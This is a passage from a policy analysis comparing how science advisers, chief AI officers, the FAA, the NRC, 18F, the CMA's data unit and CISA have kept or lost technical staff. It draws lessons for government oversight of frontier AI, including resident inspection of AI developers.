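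By then Carty had lost his influence. The government could move the office without publicly deciding to abolish it, and the move made the closure easier to defend because nobody was using the adviser. The case suggests that whom an adviser reports to can matter more than whether the post exists.

Canada's Liberals promised a chief science adviser in the 2015 election campaign and appointed Mona Nemer, a heart researcher, in September 2017. The country had by then been without a national science adviser for more than nine years. Nemer advised both the prime minister and the science minister, with a secretariat that cost $2 million a year, according to Research Money's *Dr Mona Nemer named Chief Science Advisor to PM, science minister*. The Liberals won the next three elections, in 2019, 2021 and 2025, so no rival party has yet had the chance to close the new office.

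The European Commission appointed its first chief scientific adviser, the Scottish biologist Anne Glover, under President José Manuel Barroso. She started in 2012 with a handful of staff. In 2014 Greenpeace and other campaign groups urged Barroso's successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, to scrap the post. They objected to Glover's views on genetically modified crops and argued that the job concentrated too much influence in one person. Many scientists defended the post, but Juncker let it lapse when he took office that November.

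It is unclear how much the campaign influenced Juncker, because he was also reorganising the office to which Glover's post belonged. In 2015 he replaced her with a group of seven scientific advisers, a support unit in the Commission's research department, and evidence reviews by Europe's scientific academies. That arrangement has continued under two later Commissions. Opponents can't discredit the whole system by attacking one adviser's opinion, and the support unit keeps its records and contacts when advisers leave. However, the group's full reports usually take many months, whereas one trusted adviser can answer a president the same afternoon.

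### Do networks outlast single posts?

Supporters of adviser networks say the networks last because members train and replace one another. There is some evidence of this in Britain. Angela McLean advised the defence ministry before she became the government's chief scientific adviser in 2023. Chris Whitty published a health research strategy the month before Lucy Chappell succeeded him as the health department's chief scientific adviser, and she kept it. Government guidance asks advisers to give about a year's notice and help train their successors. Most also have a deputy who is a permanent civil servant, and the deputy probably does more to retain expertise than the advisers' weekly meetings do.

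But members can rarely stand in for one another as subject experts. A volcanologist could keep the defence ministry's scientific work moving but could not take over from a machine learning specialist. The network also did not prevent the defence vacancy, even though its guidance says that ministries should start planning a year ahead.

Britain's network of departmental advisers can't be the main reason its system has lasted more than 60 years, when Carty's post in Canada lasted four. For most of those 60 years, Britain had a single chief adviser and few departmental ones, and the chief adviser's post became secure before the network existed. Groups also aren't always safer than single posts. Canada dropped its Council of Science and Technology Advisors in 2007, a year before it abolished Carty's post, according to *Reflections on science advisory systems* (2023).

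A more likely explanation is that Britain's chief adviser had a permanent office and became useful to prime ministers of both main parties, in crises and in ordinary times. Such an office still needs a host department. In 2024 McLean told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that her office, the Government Office for Science, belonged to DSIT only "for pay and rations" and was otherwise independent (*Government Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2024). In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT. Its *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office and science to the business department, but did not mention the Government Office for Science.

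Reorganisations like this use up staff time even when nobody loses a job. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had only just recovered from its creation when the government dismantled it. The government still has some of the network's experience, though. Vallance, a former chief adviser who became science minister, became chair of the new AI Taskforce that month, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026). His appointment kept a former adviser near the prime minister when Jade Leung left as AI adviser in September, but a minister has to defend the policy that an adviser is supposed to challenge.

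### What an adviser can do about AI

Krebs, who once ran the Food Standards Agency, told the Lords that an adviser must know whom to ask and be an "intelligent customer" for expert advice. This is mostly what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. Such an adviser can find specialists who have no stake in a developer's success, and can explain AISI's results and their caveats to a minister. McLean tells ministers that they can recognise a real expert by asking for the explanation again in different words. People who are only repeating what they have heard can't do this, so the question is also useful with a company's lobbyist.

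An adviser can't test a frontier model alone, because that takes a team like AISI's. Even reading the evidence takes more time than most advisers have. A four-person-month review, like the one of Google DeepMind's safety case, would take up all of an adviser's time for five months at four days a week. An adviser with a budget can commission the work instead. The defence adviser, for example, funds research through the ministry's laboratory, and about half of it goes on to companies and universities.

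An adviser's own research field matters more here than it usually does. Johnson specialises in machine learning for systems where a failure could endanger people, which is close to what a safety case needs. One of his first tasks was the response to the faulty CrowdStrike update, which at first looked like a cyber attack. He worried that a cyber team might decide the incident was not its job and that nobody else would take charge. He worked with the intelligence agencies and the Cabinet Office on a joint response. An incident caused by an AI agent could easily be left with nobody in charge for the same reason, and an adviser with contacts in several ministries is well placed to notice.

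SAGE would find it harder to recruit experts for an AI emergency than for an epidemic. Many leading experts on viruses work in universities and public laboratories, while most people with inside knowledge of the newest AI models work for the companies that built them. If SAGE recruited through personal contacts again, it could end up asking a developer's staff to judge that developer's failure. It would be safer to recruit experts openly, record their financial interests and arrange their security clearances before an emergency.

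### America's chief AI officers

Most large American agencies must appoint a chief AI officer, whose job is closer to management than to a chief scientific adviser's, despite the similar title. The White House budget office, OMB, required the posts in March 2024, under President Biden. The officers were to coordinate their agency's use of AI, encourage it and manage its risks. OMB replaced those instructions in April 2025, under President Trump, but kept the posts. The White House now describes the officers as advocates for AI who should not be supervising layers of bureaucracy.

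The officers' main duty is therefore to help their agency adopt AI, though they also do some oversight of the agency's own systems. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits or medical care, agencies must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. An officer who finds that a product fails can keep the agency from using it. But officers have no general power to examine a developer's other models or its safety claims, and can learn about these only as far as the supplier's contract allows.

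Chief AI officers also lack the independence that the Lords wanted for scientific advisers. Agencies can give the title to an official who already has another job, and many chose their chief information or data officer. An official whose success depends on rolling out AI has a reason to overlook its faults. The 2025 instructions worsen this conflict by letting the officer waive the safety requirements for a particular system, with a written justification and a report to OMB.

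The post survived the change of administration, when most of Biden's AI recruits lost their jobs, probably in part because both presidents wanted agencies to use more AI and an agency could reassign the title without hiring anyone. OMB also brings the officers together in a council, which could spread good testing methods in much the same way as the British advisers' weekly meetings. An agency that wanted a firmer check could keep its chief AI officer in charge of adoption and give the power to grant waivers to someone else, such as its chief scientist.

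## Technical staff at aviation, nuclear and digital agencies

Aviation and nuclear regulators have to keep up with companies' engineers every working day, while an adviser can question them just occasionally. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the checking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) trains inspectors and stations them at power plants. Government digital teams are much newer, and two of the best-known American ones were closed or reorganized in 2025.

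### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing's engineers

Before a new airliner can carry passengers in the United States, the FAA must certify its design. Certification takes thousands of findings that a part or system meets the rules, and federal law has long let the FAA delegate many of them to private engineers. Under the present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA authorises a whole company to make these findings. Boeing chose and paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers.

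The FAA's Boeing office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted as delegates, or about 32 per staff member and 60 per technical staff member. These ratios are rough, because many delegates made routine findings and FAA specialists elsewhere also helped.

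FAA engineers are supposed to review the new, complicated and dangerous parts of a design themselves and delegate the rest. They have to recognise which parts are dangerous, working largely from the manufacturer's descriptions.

### How the 737 MAX software passed review

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have drawn closer attention from the FAA. The committee also found that Boeing let the software act on a reading from a single sensor and assumed that pilots would correct any malfunction, although most of them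 did not know MCAS existed.

In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it also worked at low speeds and could move the tail surface about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers did not.

In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler. Boeing did not share the test result, and the rules did not require it to. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency.

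The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. After the first, the FAA's Boeing office drafted a report on its oversight of the system. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed. They never finished it, and said this was because events had made it outdated.

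After 18 months of work, the House committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, but the inspector general's 2021 audit supports much of it. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS. The process itself therefore allowed the gap. The FAA employed engineers who could have understood MCAS, but they did not know they needed to look at it closely.

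### Could the FAA do all the work itself?

Defenders of delegation usually argue that no agency could employ enough people to replace it. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Defenders also argue that a manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft best, and that American air travel became very safe while the FAA was delegating heavily. Even the inspector general credited the agency with an "admirable safety record" over decades, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

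This is a good argument for delegating routine findings, but the FAA could have expanded its 47-person Boeing office without hiring 10,000 people. Elwell's figures imply about $180,000 per employee, so doubling the office would have cost around $8.5 million a year. The extra engineers could have concentrated on whatever was new.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. But the FAA now has to approve the people large manufacturers pick as delegates, and manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The act also lets the FAA fine supervisors who pressure delegates.

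The FAA is still not an equal match for Boeing, despite new rules. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced an FAA simulator test of pilots' reaction times while the MAX was being recertified. In October 2024 the inspector general called the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories "not effective", partly because the agency did not use data to decide what to audit (AIN's *DOT IG* (2024)). That finding doesn't assess the 2020 act, because factory oversight is separate from design certification, but FAA staff had trouble deciding what to examine in both areas.

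### How the NRC trains inspectors

The NRC does far more of its own checking. It began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978, starting with 20 people, and had them at every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant now has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and listen to workers who have safety concerns. The NRC counted about 150 resident inspectors in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

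An inspector who works at one plant for years learns it well but may also grow fond of the people who run it. The NRC therefore discourages inspectors from socializing with plant employees, requires them to disclose existing relationships, and reassigns them after seven years at most. The limit used to be five years, and in NRC (1997), a paper on changing it, staff described the aim as balancing objectivity and experience.

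Rotation is also hard on the inspectors. An early study, GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, estimated that a move would cost each inspector an average of $7,700 out of pocket. The NRC had not yet forced anyone to move, because it feared that many would resign. Rotating AI testers between companies would require fewer of them to move house.

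Training at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) dates largely from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Investigators recommended better technical training for NRC staff, and in 1980 the agency moved its courses to a centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, near a large nuclear operator (NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Technical Training Center* (2007)). Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), staff have 24 months to qualify. They study, work under a mentor and keep a record of completed tasks, and can do limited inspections under supervision once they reach the basic level. A board of at least three people examines them at the end. Resident inspectors take a refresher course every three years, and an operations inspector who moves to a new site must train on its type of reactor.

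If AISI took two years to train people, its 24-month appointments would end at about the time the recruits qualified. Training this long is practical for the NRC because its staff stay. Before 2025, typically 7% of them left each year, which in a steady state implies an average stay of about 14 years, so two years of training take up about a seventh of that time.

New graduates can join the NRC through an 18-month apprenticeship, with three months of classes followed by three five-month placements. The first three cohorts produced 71 graduates, and the agency planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026. At the NRC's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), the agency's head of personnel said that two years earlier nobody could tell who across the agency had completed a given qualification. Her staff have since put the records for more than 80 programmes in one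 place.

### Industry fees and the staff who left anyway

Fees from nuclear companies cover $929 million of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) $1.0 billion budget for fiscal year 2026, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Companies pay annual fees, plus hourly fees when the NRC reviews an application or inspects a plant. They can't refuse, because they need a licence to operate, and they don't choose who inspects them. This makes the fees less of a threat to independence than a company's voluntary grant for a fellowship.

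Congress still decides how much the NRC can spend, and presidents have found ways to influence the agency. In May 2025, President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules, speed up licensing and cap what it charges for reviews. He dismissed one of its commissioners the next month. The fee caps took effect in October 2026.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost staff despite its fee income. Between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, 510 permanent employees left and 59 joined, or one for every eight or nine who left. The ratio was similar for the federal technology workforce as a whole. Two-thirds of those who left the NRC retired, and 112 took part in the government's deferred resignation programme. The agency's head of personnel said that losing so many senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum".

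The NRC had a budget for 2,802 full-time posts in fiscal year 2026 but expected to fill only about 2,453, so lack of money can't explain the shortfall. A hiring freeze lasted until January 2026, and a reorganisation left staff unsure of their jobs. Departures have slowed since. From April to June 2026, 68 people left and 55 joined.

The agency was also slow to use the powers it gained under the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to hire directly, pay more and award bonuses. Two years after the act, it had awarded $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and had not used the other two powers, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026. Officials wanted to finish the reorganisation and a new workforce-planning tool first, but the tool was repeatedly delayed.

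The NRC has some reason to be careful about hiring. It expanded after 2005 because it expected many applications for new reactors, then had to shrink when most of the expected growth did not happen. In 2017, GAO criticised it for setting staffing goals only two years ahead (Government Executive, 2017).

This time NRC staff do have new reactor designs to review, along with the restart of three closed plants, against deadlines of 12 to 18 months. They are also revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter asks whether anyone has assessed the combined effect on safety. The White House's proposed 2027 budget would nevertheless cut 196 posts (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026)). An Energy Department lawyer, Seth Cohen, had earlier said the NRC would almost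 certainly grow (Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*).

So far the NRC has kept up on the measures it publishes. In the spring of 2026, only one review of a change to a reactor's licence overran the new 12-month target. But a tired team can meet a deadline by asking fewer questions, and shallow reviews are much harder to count than late ones.

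### What happened to 18F and the US Digital Service

Both teams began in 2014, a few months after the government's health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, failed at launch. 18F belonged to GSA, the federal purchasing agency, and other agencies paid 18F to build software or help them buy it. Its staff helped create a set of standard web designs and Login.gov, which lets people use one account for many government services. The US Digital Service worked from the White House and sent small groups to agencies in trouble. It helped rebuild the website for veterans and worked with the tax authority on a free filing service.

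Both teams gave the government people who could tell whether a contractor's plan made sense, though neither regulated anyone. Agencies had often lacked this ability, which is close to what AI oversight needs.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and gave it to Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. About 40 of its original staff lost their jobs in February. Another 21 resigned together later that month, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. Around 1 March, GSA closed 18F, which managers called non-critical, and dismissed its remaining staff of about 90.

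In a narrow legal sense they were right, because no law required anything that only 18F could do. Most of its staff were on fixed terms of two to four years, like many of the AI recruits who lost their jobs in the same months. 18F depended on fees, as the NRC does, but the agencies that paid them were free to go elsewhere, whereas nuclear plants have to pay the NRC. In 2016 GSA's inspector general found that 18F had lost more than $31 million since its launch.

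Login.gov outlived 18F because it had become a separate programme that other agencies relied on. Such reliance can keep a working product running without saving the group that would have built the next one.

### The data unit at Britain's competition regulator

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a regulator, created an in-house data, technology and analytics unit in 2018–19 under Stefan Hunt, an economist from the financial regulator. The unit's data scientists, engineers and behavioural scientists work on cases alongside lawyers and economists.

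For a study of online advertising published in 2020, the CMA used its legal powers to get search data from Google and Microsoft. Its analysts could then test for themselves whether Google's greater number of searches gave it an advantage, especially with rare queries. The CMA needed data scientists to make use of the data, and without its legal powers it would have had to rely on the companies to share it voluntarily.

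The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since given the unit more to do. It lets the CMA set rules for the most powerful technology firms and require them to carry out a specified test or demonstration of their systems, which AISI can't require for frontier models.

The unit continued after Hunt left. The CMA also kept it in 2025, when ministers replaced the authority's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business and the authority planned to cut about a tenth of its jobs. The change of chair raises a question about independence, but a new chair who wanted to drop the technical work would have to explain how the CMA could enforce the act without it.

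### CISA's missing third

A statute has done less to protect staffing at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Congress established the agency in 2018, and it began 2025 with about 3,300 people. By August 2026 it had lost roughly a third of its staff, and House Democrats were asking GAO to find out which capabilities it had lost as a result (DiMolfetta (2026), in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*).

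A headcount doesn't show what work an agency can still do. If every team shrinks by a third, all of them may keep working, with difficulty, but if the only four people who can test a water plant's controls resign, that testing stops even though the total hardly changes. An agency that records who is qualified for what, as the NRC now does, can at least see such a gap and start training a replacement. CISA's gaps now matter for AI too, because it shares responsibility for the cyber tests in President Trump's June 2026 order.

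### Legal duties, careers and money

| Body | Work that the law requires | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Certifying aircraft designs | Mostly permanent | Aviation taxes and Congress |
| NRC | Licensing and inspecting reactors | Mostly permanent | Fees that companies must pay |
| CMA unit | Supports the CMA's enforcement | Mostly permanent | The CMA's budget |
| CISA | Protecting civilian government networks | Mostly permanent | Congress, each year |
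| 18F | None of its own | Mostly fixed terms | Fees from willing agencies |
| US Digital Service | None of its own | Fixed terms | White House budget |

A legal duty seems to matter most. The four bodies with a duty that needs technical skill still do the work, however thinly. A duty also gives a government a reason to rebuild. The NRC started recruiting again in 2026 because companies were waiting for licences that only it could issue, and an industry that wants its paperwork on time can be a useful ally when a regulator asks for staff. (The industry's interest is in speed, however, and it may not lobby as hard for thoroughness.)

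But an agency can meet a duty without performing it well. The FAA met its duty to certify the MAX, but the engineers who did the work didn't understand a critical system. To perform its duty well, an agency also needs to offer careers that keep good technical people. At the NRC, an apprentice can become an inspector, then the senior inspector at a plant, and later a manager or a specialist. 18F could offer interesting work but limited long-term career prospects.

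Long careers also concentrate knowledge among people who can retire whenever the job becomes unpleasant, as hundreds of NRC staff did at once. Recruiting apprentices every year spreads out the ages of staff. The NRC began doing this in 2026, having previously recruited them every other year.

Steady funding ranks third on this evidence. It lets an agency train people for work they will do years later, and 18F suffered without it. But the NRC had funding for about 350 more people than it employed.

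### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft and reactors change slowly. The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so an engineer who learned the 737 in 1990 still knew a good deal about it in 2015. If an AI tester took 24 months to qualify, several new generations of models would come out in that time. The NRC's practice of refresher training would suit AI agencies better than its syllabus would, with refreshers every few months instead of every three years.

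Nuclear inspectors can also rely on settled engineering standards, such as how thick a pipe should be and how often to test a pump, and an examining board can mark their answers right or wrong. AI has few such standards, even for cyber attacks, as GAO found in November 2026. AI testers therefore have to do research as well as inspection, so agencies need people more like AISI's scientists than like most resident inspectors.

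The biggest difference between nuclear and AI oversight is licensing. A reactor can't start without the NRC's permission, and this requirement gives the agency its access, its fees and much of its political protection. Britain and the United States don't legally require such permission for frontier models. Developers there run most of their own safety tests and decide what to report, so they have more discretion than the FAA ever delegated to Boeing. The EU's AI Office doesn't license models before release either.

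Even so, resident inspection of AI companies might require quite few people. NRC staff spent an average of 5,081 hours on inspection-related work for each operating reactor site in 2025. At the same rate, inspecting five leading developers would take about 25,000 hours a year, or 14 full-time people. AI companies might need more attention than a reactor, and the inspectors would need enough skill to be useful. But a government that can staff AISI could easily employ 14 inspectors, provided that it first obtains the legal right to send them in.
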